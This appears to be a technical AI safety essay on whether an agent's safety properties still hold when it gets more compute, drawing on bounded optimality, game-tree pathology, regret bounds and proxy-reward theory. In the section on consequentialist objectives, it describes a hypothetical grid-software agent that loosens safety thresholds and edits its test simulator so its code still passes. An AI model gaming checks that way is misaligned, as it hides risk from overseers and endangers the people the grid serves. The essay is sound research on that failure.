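Against a fixed opponent, this is bounded optimality with a limit on memory. If the safety property is "never betrays a player who has always cooperated", a check at 4 states passes, but a check at 5 can fail because betrayal gains a single extra point. The number of states at which this changes depends on the payoffs. If a lone betrayer earns 4 points instead of 5, an early betrayal loses more than the last one gains, so nothing beats tit-for-tat until an automaton can count every round. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, gives the general result for this version, which is that two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium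 whenever the automata must have at least 2 states and fewer states than there are rounds.

Once both players can count to the last round, two tit-for-tat players are no longer in equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian, citing Neyman's theorem, noted that cooperation can still survive in other forms. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives the exact bounds from his original 1985 result. For any positive integer k and a large enough number of rounds T, if both automata have at least T^(1/k) states and at most T^k, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. For k = 3 and a thousand rounds, the permitted range would run from 10 states to a billion, provided a thousand rounds is enough for the theorem to apply.

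A later theorem in the same paper limits the size of only the smaller automaton. This size, m, must grow without bound as T increases, but more slowly than any exponential function of T, so that (log m)/T tends to zero. Neyman notes that Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis stated a special case in 1994. It applies to games with rational payoffs, and only to outcomes that a single pair of moves produces, such as mutual cooperation. They also had a result for a wider set of outcomes when the sizes of both automata are less than exponential in T.

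Cooperation does eventually fail when the automata are allowed enough states. For every game there is a constant c such that, if every automaton in a game of T rounds may have at least e^(cT) states, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for players with no limits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both players betray each other in every round at equilibrium. Neyman calls this theorem very easy, and it can be understood by counting states. Over 10 rounds, an automaton with 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 states can play any strategy, because it can store a separate instruction for every sequence of moves the opponent might have made.

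Players with between 10 and 1,023 states can count the rounds, so something else has to keep them cooperating. Wu and Luo, in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, describe how Papadimitriou and Yannakakis did this by filling up the opponent's memory. Each player opens with a random sequence of moves, its "business card", which the other has to memorise. After some rounds that even out the scores, the players cooperate for a while. Each then plays back the two cards, combined digit by digit, to prove that it still remembers them, and the cycle of cooperation and proof repeats. Any deviation leads to betrayal for the rest of the game.

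An automaton that uses its states to store a card has none left for counting to the last round. This also explains why the limit is exponential in T. Telling apart all possible cards of d moves takes about 2^d states, so the card's length only has to be about the logarithm of the number of states to fill them. If the number of states is exponential in T, such a card would take up a large part of the game.

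Mor and Rosenschein object in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that such equilibria depend on using up the machine's capacity with an elaborate pattern that collapses if there is any noise. A single misread move during the playback looks like cheating, and the punishment for cheating is permanent.

Another proposal is to limit computing time. In this version the game lasts for N ticks of a clock, and a player who has not finished computing when the tick comes makes no move. A player who wants to betray on the last tick has to compare a counter with N, and the comparison uses up a tick. The partner notices the missed move and betrays from then on, so counting leaves the player worse off. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium whenever mutual cooperation has a positive payoff.

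The crossover in this equilibrium does depend on processor speed. Mor and Rosenschein assume that a player can compare fewer than log₂ N binary digits per tick. For N = 1,000 the counter has 10 digits, so the argument fails for a machine that can compare all 10 in one tick. Their equilibrium is not robust to noise either, because the players also punish a single lapse for ever. Mor and Rosenschein add the option of changing partners partly for this reason.

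How a model limits memory can matter as much as how much memory it allows. Rubinstein lets the game go on for ever and assumes that each player prefers the smaller of two automata that earn the same, rather than capping the number of states. Full cooperation is then not a solution. Two tit-for-tat players never use the state that punishes betrayal, so each prefers an automaton without it, but a player who cannot punish gives the other a reason to betray. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) reduce players' payoffs for the memory they use and let them choose their automata at random. They prove that the full range of outcomes, including cooperation, is then possible again.

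These theorems show only that players could cooperate without either having a reason to change strategy, not that they will cooperate. Mutual betrayal is also an equilibrium at every size. But if a designer relied on limited memory to keep two systems cooperating, a large enough upgrade would remove that limit.

### Searching deeper and choosing worse

Keeping the same program doesn't necessarily avoid these problems. Graham's scheduling examples have already shown that an unchanged program can finish later on a larger machine. Game-playing programs are a more direct case, because extra search can make the decisions themselves worse.

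A typical chess program uses minimax search. It looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. In practice, chess programs play better when they search deeper. But Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that in an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes the program's choices more and more random, an effect called lookahead pathology.

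The proof relied on a theoretical model of the errors in the program's estimates. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, then found the same effect with a sensible way of estimating positions in an actual game, which Judea Pearl had devised for another purpose. Each square of the board starts with a random 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square is left. If it contains a 1, whoever moved last wins. Nau set the probability of a 1 at about 0.38, which gives both sides a reasonable chance however long the game is. The program estimates a position by counting the remaining 1s.

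He calculated how often the program chooses correctly when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. The table gives the results with 14 moves left, next to those for a variant described below.

| Search depth | Correct in Pearl's game | Correct in the variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 9 | 55.6% | 96.6% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 11 | 55.2% | 97.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
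| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a program that looks one move ahead chooses correctly 60% of the time, but one that looks 12 moves ahead does no better than a coin toss. At 13 moves, the search solves the game and the program never errs. Suppose the safety property is that the program chooses correctly in at least 55% of these positions. It passes at depth 9, fails at 10, passes at 11, fails at 12 and passes at 13. Passing at two depths therefore does not guarantee passing at the depths between them, even with the same code.

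A re-optimised program would avoid the problem, since a faster machine can still search one move ahead and stop. The best depth would be 1 until the machine could reach 13. The loss comes entirely from a rule that always searches as deep as the machine allows.

Counting the 1s becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks, so poor estimates near the end of the game do not explain the pathology. Nau suspected that the structure of the game was the cause. The true values of neighbouring positions are independent in Pearl's game, whereas in chess a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. To test this, he built a variant with the same board, rules and estimate, but made the strength of a position change gradually from move to move. He simulated 3,200 of these games for each length, and the pathology disappeared, as the last column of the table shows.

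In 2010, Nau and colleagues concluded that pathology is worst when players have many moves, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values and when the program's estimates take only a few distinct values. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) argues that pathology disappears if the errors in those estimates are modelled appropriately, with real numbers for values. That would explain some of the early results as artefacts of how theorists modelled errors, but not the pathology in Pearl's game, where Nau used an actual count of the squares.

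Many modern programs, including the Go program AlphaGo, instead use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one position at a time. The most common version, UCT, follows the moves with the highest total of average result so far and a bonus for having rarely been tried. A constant, c, sets the size of the bonus. When UCT reaches a new position, it estimates the position's value and uses the estimate to update the average of every position on the way there. Given unlimited time, UCT is certain to find the best move.

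Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) show in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that it can get worse before then. In their artificial games, every position is a win for one side or the other. When the player to move is winning, one move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. Every move therefore keeps the win when γ = 0, and only the guaranteed move does when γ = 1.

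For γ = 1 and a search of N positions, they prove that pathology occurs whenever c is at least √(N³/(2 log N)), even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. With a bonus this large, the search spreads evenly across the tree. Deep in the tree, the proportion of won positions below a good move is nearly the same as below a blunder. UCT judges a move by averaging everything below it, so the two averages converge and its choice between the moves becomes little better than a guess.

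The theorem requires an extreme value of c, about 330 for a search of only 100 positions. In experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 steps, with estimates that imitated those of the chess program Stockfish. The results are more worrying than the theorem, because at γ = 1 more search led to worse decisions at every value of c they tried. At γ = 0.9 the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a large bonus, and at γ = 0.5 it almost vanished.

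They distinguish this from playing badly at every budget. A program that always plays badly will fail its first test, but one that chooses well after 100 steps and badly after 10,000 will pass a short test and then fail when someone runs it for longer.

### From a solved model to a real system

A single solved model is enough to refute a general rule, even if the model is unrealistic. Solved models show that the best strategy does not always change gradually with resources, and that a fixed program sometimes decides worse when it searches further. Because the solutions are exact, a poor search for the optimum cannot have produced these effects.

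How often the effect occurs is a separate question, and small changes to a model can remove it. Minimax is pathological in Pearl's game, but Nguyen and Ramanujan saw few signs of pathology when they ran UCT on games of that type. The failure depends on the combination of program and environment, so evidence about one search method may be a poor guide to another.

Nguyen and Ramanujan measured the critical rate in chess, using deep Stockfish searches in place of the unknown true values. In roughly 40–50% of the positions they sampled, the rate was above 0.9, the range that caused problems in their artificial games. Yet deeper search has made chess programs much stronger, so the critical rate alone cannot predict pathology. The gradual changes of strength that Nau pointed to may protect chess, though not completely, because the 2010 study by Nau and colleagues found pathology in some parts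 of chess and in some versions of the board game Kalah.

Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT behaves this way in real applications, and advise users to plot the quality of its decisions against the search budget before deploying it widely. Such a plot would show the decline in Pearl's game within the first few depths. But it covers only the budgets that users can test, and they could not predict from the results at depths 1 to 12 that the program will play perfectly at depth 13.

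## Guarantees about performance, and what they leave open about behaviour

Theorists have proved guarantees that hold across whole ranges of compute budgets, including budgets far larger than any existing machine could provide. Most of these guarantees limit how much less value a program can achieve than some standard of comparison. A safety property concerns behaviour, so a guarantee about value may secure only part of it, or none.

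### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Strict bounded optimality is hard to prove for anything but simple agents, because a program fails if another program does the same job slightly faster. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO). It ignores constant factors, as computer scientists do when they ask whether the time needed to sort n items grows like n log n or like n².

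Let n measure the complexity of an environment, such as the number of cities in a route-planning problem. V\*(l, M, n, **E**) is the lowest value that program l earns on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and kM is a version of M with k times the speed (or k times the memory). Program l is worst-case ABO on M if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n > n₀,

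V\*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, **E**)

Because of the order of the quantifiers, the designer has to find a single k and a single n₀ that work against every rival. Informally, the program is basically sound if all it needs is a machine faster by some constant factor.

The guarantee does not constrain the program's behaviour below n₀. It also sets no upper limit on the factor k, though Russell and Subramanian would not be satisfied with an enormous one. The inequality compares l on the faster machine with other programs on the old one, so it does not show that l is the best program for the faster machine.

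Programs A and B from the earlier example, where delay steadily reduces value, show how loose the standard is. A is the better program at speed 1, with a value of 0.5, so it is ABO with k = 1. But B achieves the same value on a machine 2.5 times as fast, so it is also ABO on the original machine, with k = 2.5. A developer who knew only that a program was ABO could not tell whether it was the harmless A or the harmful B.

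### One program for every deadline

The best program usually depends on how urgent the task is. Russell and Subramanian prove that a single program, which they call universal, can be asymptotically bounded optimal (ABO) however the reward depends on time, as long as the ranking of the possible actions stays the same. They illustrate the construction with their three rules: r1 (quality 0.2, 2 seconds), r2 (0.5, 5 seconds) and r3 (0.7, 7 seconds).

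The designer starts with a deadline of 1 second and keeps doubling it, to 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each deadline, the designer finds the best program. No rule finishes within 1 second. Only r1 finishes within 2 seconds, and it is still the only one within 4. All three finish within 8 seconds, and r3 is the best of them. The universal program runs these programs one after another:

[nothing, r1, r1, r3, …]

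When the real deadline arrives, the agent acts on the best recommendation it has so far.

A machine four times as fast makes up for the wasted work. Suppose another program on the original machine gives its answer at time t. The next deadline in the doubling sequence, D, is less than 2t, and the best program for D is at least as good as the other program. Running that best program and all the earlier ones takes at most D + D/2 + D/4 + … = 2D, which is less than 4t. On the faster machine, the universal program therefore has an answer at least as good by time t. If the component programs are only ABO, the required speedup is 4 times the largest of their constants.

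Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds. On the original machine, r1 followed by r2 is an optimal program, and so is r2 alone. Both have a value of 0.25. The table shows the rule each program acts on.

| Deadline arrives after | r1 then r2, speed 1 | r2 alone, speed 1 | Universal, speed 1 | Universal, speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | none | none | none | r1 |
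| 3 seconds | r1 | none | r1 | r3 |
| 6 seconds | r1 | r2 | r1 | r3 |
| 8 seconds | r2 | r2 | r1 | r3 |
| Value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

The two tied programs act differently whenever the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, which happens half the time, and no guarantee about value can give a reason to choose one over the other.

At speed 4 the universal program is at least as good as r1 followed by r2 at every moment, yet it never runs r2. This is because r2 is the best rule only for deadlines between 5 and 7 seconds, and the doubling sequence goes from 4 to 8. If the designer had started from 1.5 seconds, the sequence would have been 1.5, 3, 6 and 12, and the program [nothing, r1, r2, r3, …]. The theorem covers both versions, because it requires only that the starting interval be shorter than the quickest rule. Whether the agent ever uses r2 therefore depends on an arbitrary choice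 of starting interval.

Suppose the safety property is that the agent never acts on r3. On the original machine the universal program satisfies it, because r3 would finish only after 11 seconds. If the machine is more than 10% faster, r3 finishes before some of the deadlines, and at speed 4 the agent acts on it 72.5% of the time. The program has not changed and the proof still holds, but the safety property fails. Similarly, the sequence r1, r2, r3 is also optimal at speed 1, where it behaves exactly like r1 followed by r2, but it begins to act on r3 above speed 1.4.

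Russell and Subramanian also tested the construction on their simulated mail sorter. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program had higher throughput and accuracy than the optimal program for the original machine, at every rate of arriving letters they tried. Throughput and accuracy are averages, so they do not determine which letters the sorter misreads.

If delay reduces utility at a constant rate and there is no deadline, the universal program gets no signal to stop. The designer has to supply a target quality, and the agent acts as soon as it has a recommendation that good. It would stop after r1 with a target of 0.2 but go on to r3 with a target of 0.7. The theorem sets the target at the quality that the best program for that rate would reach, so a change in the rate can change the agent's behaviour without any change to its code.

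### Would good designs stay the same?

Russell and Subramanian speculate that ABO designs should be stable over fairly wide variations in machine speed, machine size and the complexity of the environment. The exceptions are machines so small that slight changes in speed or size significantly alter the best design, and machines powerful enough to compute perfect decisions in time. If the conjecture is true in a strong enough form, a safety check on one machine might carry over to many others.

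The definition of ABO does not imply the conjecture, because the definition concerns one machine M at a time and lets both k and n₀ depend on M. Program A is ABO at speed 1, but its value never rises above 0.6 at any speed. Program B passes 0.6 at speed 3.33. On machines up to speed 3, A matches the best program without extra speed. At speed 3.3, it needs a machine ten times as fast to do so. From speed 3.33 onwards, no speedup is enough, so A is no longer ABO.

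B does better, because it is ABO at every speed from 1 upwards with k no greater than 2.5. So the example contains a stable design, as the conjecture predicts, but that design is the harmful one. A developer who tested the best program at speed 1 would have tested A instead.

The conjecture needs a test for "too small" that does not depend on whether the best program changes. Without one, a defender could say that a machine with a speed near 3 is too small because a slight increase there changes the best program. If every machine near a crossover counts as too small, the conjecture is true by definition and predicts nothing. The exception for machines that are too powerful is easier to apply, at least in principle. For example, it covers a machine that can solve Pearl's board-splitting game outright.

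To make the conjecture useful, someone would have to fix a range of machines in advance and prove that one program is ABO on all of them with the same modest k. Such a proof would show that developers could keep one design and stay competitive. For safety, they would also need to know that the design behaves acceptably at every speed in the range, because the universal program did not.

If developers search for a new program on each machine, they need a different guarantee. It would be enough to prove that, on every machine in the range, any program that violates the safety property scores at least some margin below the best program that satisfies it. A search that always gets closer to the optimum than that margin would then never return a program that violates the property. For A and B, the margin is 0.6 at speed 1, 0.15 at speed 2 and zero at speed 3.

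Russell and Subramanian prove the kind of theorem about search that this argument requires, for an agent that learns its rules from experience. If each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the true value, the resulting program is, with high probability, within ε + 2ε_q of the optimum. With ε = 0.01 and ε_q = 0.005, the shortfall is at most 0.02. In the example, such a search would avoid B with high probability up to a speed of about 2.8. At 2.9 it might return B, which is only 0.01 worse than A at that speed.

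They expect less stability from an agent that keeps learning while it works. If its program is too small to contain a lasting solution, the agent will have to keep rewriting the program as each version becomes obsolete. A result about one fixed design would not apply to such an agent, even on a single machine.

### Regret bounds

Most modern guarantees for learning systems are instead regret bounds. An agent makes a long series of decisions, and its regret is its total loss minus that of some benchmark, often the single best option in hindsight. A regret bound limits this difference whatever the environment does, within stated assumptions.

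Falck and Orton (2022), in *Trading Off Resource Budgets For Improved Regret Bounds*, study how such a limit changes with the compute budget. Problems arrive one at a time, and the agent has N problem-solving programs. It can run B of them in parallel on each problem and keep the cheapest result, where cost is a number between 0 and 1. Their algorithm keeps a running total of each solver's costs, subtracts some random noise from each total, and runs the B solvers with the lowest results. After T problems its expected regret, compared with the best single solver, is at most

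2 · T^(1/(B+1)) · (1 + ln N)^(B/(B+1))

For 100 solvers and a million problems, this limit is about 4,700 with a budget of one solver, 230 with three and 25 with fourteen. Once the budget B is about as large as the logarithm of the number of problems T, the limit stops growing with T.

A larger budget improves this guarantee, but it can also let more solvers influence the agent. With B = 1, the agent mostly relies on the solver with the lowest total. With B = 14, it also runs the solver in fourteenth place and uses that solver's answer whenever it has the lowest loss. A larger budget can therefore reduce regret while violating a safety property that forbids the agent from using a particular solver's answers. The benchmark is also the best single solver at every budget, so the guarantee again compares a program with a large budget to one with a small budget.

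The guarantee also requires the agent's choices to be unpredictable. Falck and Orton show that any deterministic algorithm with B < N can have regret of (1 − B/N)T, because an adversary can give a loss of 1 to the solvers the algorithm is about to run. If it runs 14 of 100 solvers on each of a million problems, that regret is 860,000. An algorithm with low worst-case regret must therefore choose partly at random, so two copies of it may run different solvers on the same problem. Randomness also appears in other models of limited computation. In *Computationally bounded rationality from three perspectives*, Orton (2023) considers games like chess in which players can memorise strong moves beforehand but have limited memory, and calculates how random the best strategies are.

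The budget can also be memory. *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts* (Aamand, 2023) considers an agent that follows the advice of n experts but has memory of only about n^δ, with δ between 0 and 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on n, the regret bound grows as T^(1/(1+δ)). It is T^(2/3) for δ = 1/2 and approaches √T, the usual rate without a memory limit, as δ approaches 1.

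These are upper limits, so they leave open whether a better algorithm could do as well on a small budget. *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints* (2025) settles this for problems in which K experts are themselves learning and the agent has a budget of M per round. In the hardest cases, exploring the experts adds regret of at least order √(KT/M) over T rounds, whatever the algorithm. The proposed method matches the full lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For these problems, a small budget therefore forces higher regret, and quadrupling the budget halves the part that comes from exploration.

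### What Kosoy hopes to prove

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy wants to use guarantees of this kind to make advanced AI safe. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) she proposes a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. The theory must cover agents with limited computing power, because AIXI, the idealised agent she starts from, is uncomputable. Researchers could then prove that a design is aligned within a model and concentrate on whether the model's assumptions hold. She compares this to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure does not protect a user whose password is their birthday.

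She thinks experiments alone give little confidence about how results extrapolate to new scales, architectures and algorithms, but that theory and experiment together can be very powerful, even if the theory cannot produce numbers by itself. The crossover from A to B supports this view, since a formula for the values of both programs would predict it and tests of A would not.

Kosoy also has a good reason to be interested in regret, because low regret limits harm if the regret bound uses the right utility. Suppose that in Falck and Orton's setting a harmful answer has a loss of 1 and any other answer a loss of 0, and that one of the 100 solvers never gives a harmful answer. The benchmark's total loss is then zero, so the regret bound limits the expected number of harmful answers. This limit falls from about 4,700 to 25 as the budget rises from one solver to fourteen. The larger budget makes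 the system safer, and nobody has to examine the solvers' code or know which one is harmless.

This result depends on the cost including every kind of harm and on the agent recognising the least harmful available answer. If the utility is wrong, the bound may apply to the wrong objective. Even with the right utility, a limit of 25 harmful answers offers little protection if a single one would be catastrophic.

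Irreversible harm is also a problem for the theory. Kosoy calls an irreversible transition a trap. In her example, one of two actions leads to a permanent reward of −1 and the other to a permanent reward of +1, but which is which depends on the environment. An agent can find out only by taking one of the actions, so no algorithm has low regret in both environments. More computing power does not help, because the agent lacks information. Computing power does matter when the agent has probabilities for the possible environments. For some simple models without traps, polynomial-time methods come close to the best plan. With traps, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic environments, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

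The known guarantees are therefore weakest where safety matters most. Kosoy treats this as an open problem for her programme, not a reason to abandon it. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group, lists navigating traps among the things her theory of "metacognitive agents" could explain. The group's larger aim is to prove that alignment methods work under clear assumptions.

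An agent with limited computation also cannot hold a complete model of a world more complex than itself. One response is to use deliberately incomplete models. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study models that specify a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In one class of these models, each situation has one recommended action, and the model predicts only that taking it will give at least a certain average value of a combined score for the reward and the next state. The model makes no prediction about the other actions. An agent can use such a model to secure a minimum level of performance, but many different courses of events are consistent with that minimum.

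The agenda's recent results on efficient algorithms concern prediction, which is simpler than action. A predictor reads a sequence of symbols and guesses each one before seeing it. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, measures a sequence's complexity, m, by the size of the smallest program that builds it by joining shorter pieces. One of her predictors makes at most on the order of m log n mistakes on a sequence of length n, and its memory use has a similar bound. On highly regular sequences, it makes at most on the order of (log n)² mistakes and runs in nearly linear time.

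Kosoy (2026) finds in *Stringological sequence prediction III* that a faster predictor may have to cover fewer sequences. An earlier algorithm in the series runs in polynomial time and has a good mistake bound for a broad class of patterns, but she had no useful bound on its memory use. The new algorithm needs very little time and memory on suitable sequences, but its guarantee is useful only for a narrower class. She leaves open whether the trade-off is unavoidable.

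If the broader prediction algorithm is slower, the choice of predictor will depend on the compute budget. A small machine might have to use the fast algorithm, while a larger one could use the broader one. Both algorithms would have a proved limit on the number of mistakes, but neither limit determines where the mistakes fall. If one symbol in the sequence is a warning of danger, the broader algorithm may miss it when the fast one would have predicted it correctly, even if the broader one makes fewer mistakes overall.

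None of this theory yet covers the neural networks in today's AI systems. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Petillo that researchers have no good mathematical account of why deep learning works, and that it is extremely unclear whether a system's alignment would survive far outside its training data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly warns in *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, that a model can do well on its training objective "yet act unsafely in a different setting", for instance because the inputs change or an adversary chooses them. A regret bound for the training setting would not rule this out.

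### Carrying a safety property to a larger machine

Developers who want a safety property to still hold when more compute is available can include it in the utility function, restrict which programs they run, or prove the property again for each new program.

Penalising violations is appealing because it makes every guarantee about value a guarantee about harm too. In the earlier example, the right penalty seemed to depend on what a larger machine might be able to run, but it need not if utility has an upper limit. Suppose no program can earn more than 1 per run before penalties, and the harmless program A is available and worth 0.59 at speed 10. If the penalty for each harm is p and the best program causes harm at a rate h, its value is at most 1 − ph. Its value must also be at least 0.59, or A would be better. So h is at most 0.41/p, which is 4.1% for a penalty of 10 and 0.41% for a penalty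 of 100. This bound holds on every faster machine, even if the best program there is one that nobody has thought of yet.

A finite penalty limits the rate of harm in this way but does not reduce it to zero. A very large penalty can make the best program one that does nothing. For example, if every useful program causes some harm in at least 0.1% of runs, a penalty of 1,000 takes away at least 1 unit of utility per run on average. Undetected harms weaken the penalty.

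Restricting the programs avoids the need for a penalty. If developers consider only programs whose behaviour on the new machine satisfies the property, the best of them satisfies it too, however large the budget. The restriction loses some value, but the loss can be modest. Suppose the developers build the universal program from r1 and r2 alone, leaving out r3. The doubling deadlines then give [nothing, r1, r1, r2, …]. On the machine four times as fast, this program is worth 0.42 instead of 0.55, but it is still at least as good at every moment as r1 followed by r2 on the original machine, and it never acts on r3. The developers keep the factor-of-4 guarantee, but only relative to programs that also leave out r3. Zhu and colleagues made a similar trade with their scheduler, giving up a little average speed for a proof.

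Deciding which programs to allow is difficult. Developers can easily exclude one rule, or disconnect the chess computer from the network so that no program can reach an outside server. But by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. On a finite machine with a time limit, a check is possible in principle, but an agent that receives one of 10 percepts at each of 20 steps already has 10^20 possible histories. Developers therefore have to exclude many harmless programs along with the harmful ones, or rely on an automatic checker. A checker uses part of the budget, and as Garrabrant's point about relative scale implies, it may fail if the programs it examines become more capable and it does not.

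If developers prove the property afresh, they can choose the best program without restricting the search or finding the right penalty, and then examine only that program. But they have to wait until the new program exists and repeat the work after every change. The property may also be false of the new program, in which case they have to go back to restricting the search or keep the old program. Even a frozen program needs a new proof if the property depends on timing, as it did for the universal program, unless the original proof covered a range of speeds.

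Developers can reduce the repetition by proving a theorem about the method that produces the programs, rather than about each program in turn. The margin argument has this form, and so do the proofs Kosoy hopes for. Such a theorem would cover every program the method could return, at every budget for which its assumptions hold. For a large neural network, those assumptions would have to include a correct account of what training produces as the network grows, and nobody has one yet.

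## A proof that a wrong objective becomes dangerous as capability grows

Even without a theory of what training produces, theorists can study an agent that maximises exactly the reward its designers wrote down. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions such an agent would cause a catastrophe unless the reward contained a very large amount of information about what the designers want. In their model the danger comes from competence, and an agent that acts at random is harmless.

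### Judging outcomes and judging actions

The theorem covers objectives that score only the outcome, which Marklund and colleagues call consequentialist. A deontological objective scores the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also leaves the agent free to use methods the designer would have forbidden.

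Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent would do little damage because it would struggle to get any code change accepted.

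The designers could easily forbid editing the simulator once they had thought of it. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch any particular failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### The model

The true reward r\* scores every outcome between −1 and 1. The designers cannot write it out in full, so they give the agent a proxy reward r̂. They must fix the proxy before the agent learns the environment, so they cannot tailor it to what turns out to be possible. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. Once the agent has learned it, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

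In the model, a proxy's quality is its mutual information with the true reward, I(r\*; r̂), in bits. If the designers convey their wishes in a message of k bits, this information is at most k bits. Human ratings, handwritten rules and penalties for harm all count as part of the message.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the true reward a fully capable agent achieves when it maximises a reward function unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot maximising the output of an untrained network, by contrast, might change the world beyond recognition. Performance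 is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which can lie anywhere between V₀ and a point slightly above V̄.

### Why a safe proxy needs so many bits

The main theorem states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an unrelated one. D(a ‖ b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)), which is roughly the number of bits needed to raise a probability of success from b to a.

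The theorem has two main conditions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from one distribution, so knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another. Knowing what the agent can bring about must also not help predict which outcomes are good.

Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a simple case, to which we add numbers. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. Each outcome carries one of a million labels. The environment picks a label at random, and the agent can bring about only the outcomes with that label. From those, it chooses the outcome the proxy ranks highest.

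The designers do not know which label the environment will pick, so for the agent to be safe half of the time, the top-ranked outcome has to be safe for about half of the million labels. With an uninformed proxy, it would be safe for 1% of them. Raising 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per label, and information about one label does not help with the others, so the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits. Concentrating on some labels would not reduce the total, because the number of bits needed per label rises ever faster as the required probability of success increases.

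The general proof replaces the labels with a ranking. It first swaps the proxy for the best estimate of the true reward derivable from it, which cannot make the agent do worse. Since no outcome is attainable with probability greater than p, the agent must often settle for lower-ranked outcomes. The proxy therefore has to be informative about roughly the top 1/p outcomes.

The simple case requires only 2.33 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes, or about the length of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for the coding agent. Describing one outcome, which is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

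Multiplying these figures probably gives too high an estimate, because the designers only need to identify any one safe outcome for each contingency. If a fraction f of outcomes is safe, that takes about log₂(1/f) bits. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, each contingency takes about 40 bits, and a billion contingencies take about 5 gigabytes. No team could write that much by hand, but language models learn from much more text, and developers often build reward models from language models.

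Safe outcomes could also be far rarer. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) discusses Minecraft, a building game in which each cell of a three-dimensional grid can hold one of about 440 kinds of block. If only one arrangement of a thousand blocks were acceptable, identifying it would take about 8,800 bits. Doing this for a billion contingencies would take 1.1 terabytes, whereas a reward model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters can hold at most 0.14 terabytes. The theorem gives a precise requirement, but whether that requirement is out of reach depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a real system.

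### How much optimisation is too much

The main theorem does not contain a budget. Its agent knows the environment completely and maximises the proxy exactly. To study weaker agents, Marklund and colleagues start from P₀, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose a new mixture P that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀)

D now measures how far the new mixture is from P₀, and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent keeps P₀, and as λ grows it gives more weight to policies that score higher on the proxy.

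They prove that, however few bits the designers can send, there is a proxy and a positive λ for which the agent does better than V₀. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires only that some of the policies in P₀ have a chance of being truly better than others. The proof constructs the proxy by adding a lot of random noise to a faint copy of the true reward. A slight push towards policies that score higher on this proxy raises the true value on average, because the noise is as likely to raise the scores of bad policies as good ones.

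The law establishes that such a proxy exists, but the gain may be tiny, and most designers do not know in what way their own proxy is wrong. The law also does not identify the λ at which further pressure becomes harmful.

λ is also not a compute budget. The constrained agent still knows the environment perfectly, and working out its mixture exactly would mean evaluating every policy. Marklund and colleagues compare the constraint to two common training practices: penalising a language model for moving away from its pretrained version, and stopping training early. Early stopping is closer to a compute limit. The penalty can stay in force on a machine of any size, so a developer could buy more compute without increasing λ.

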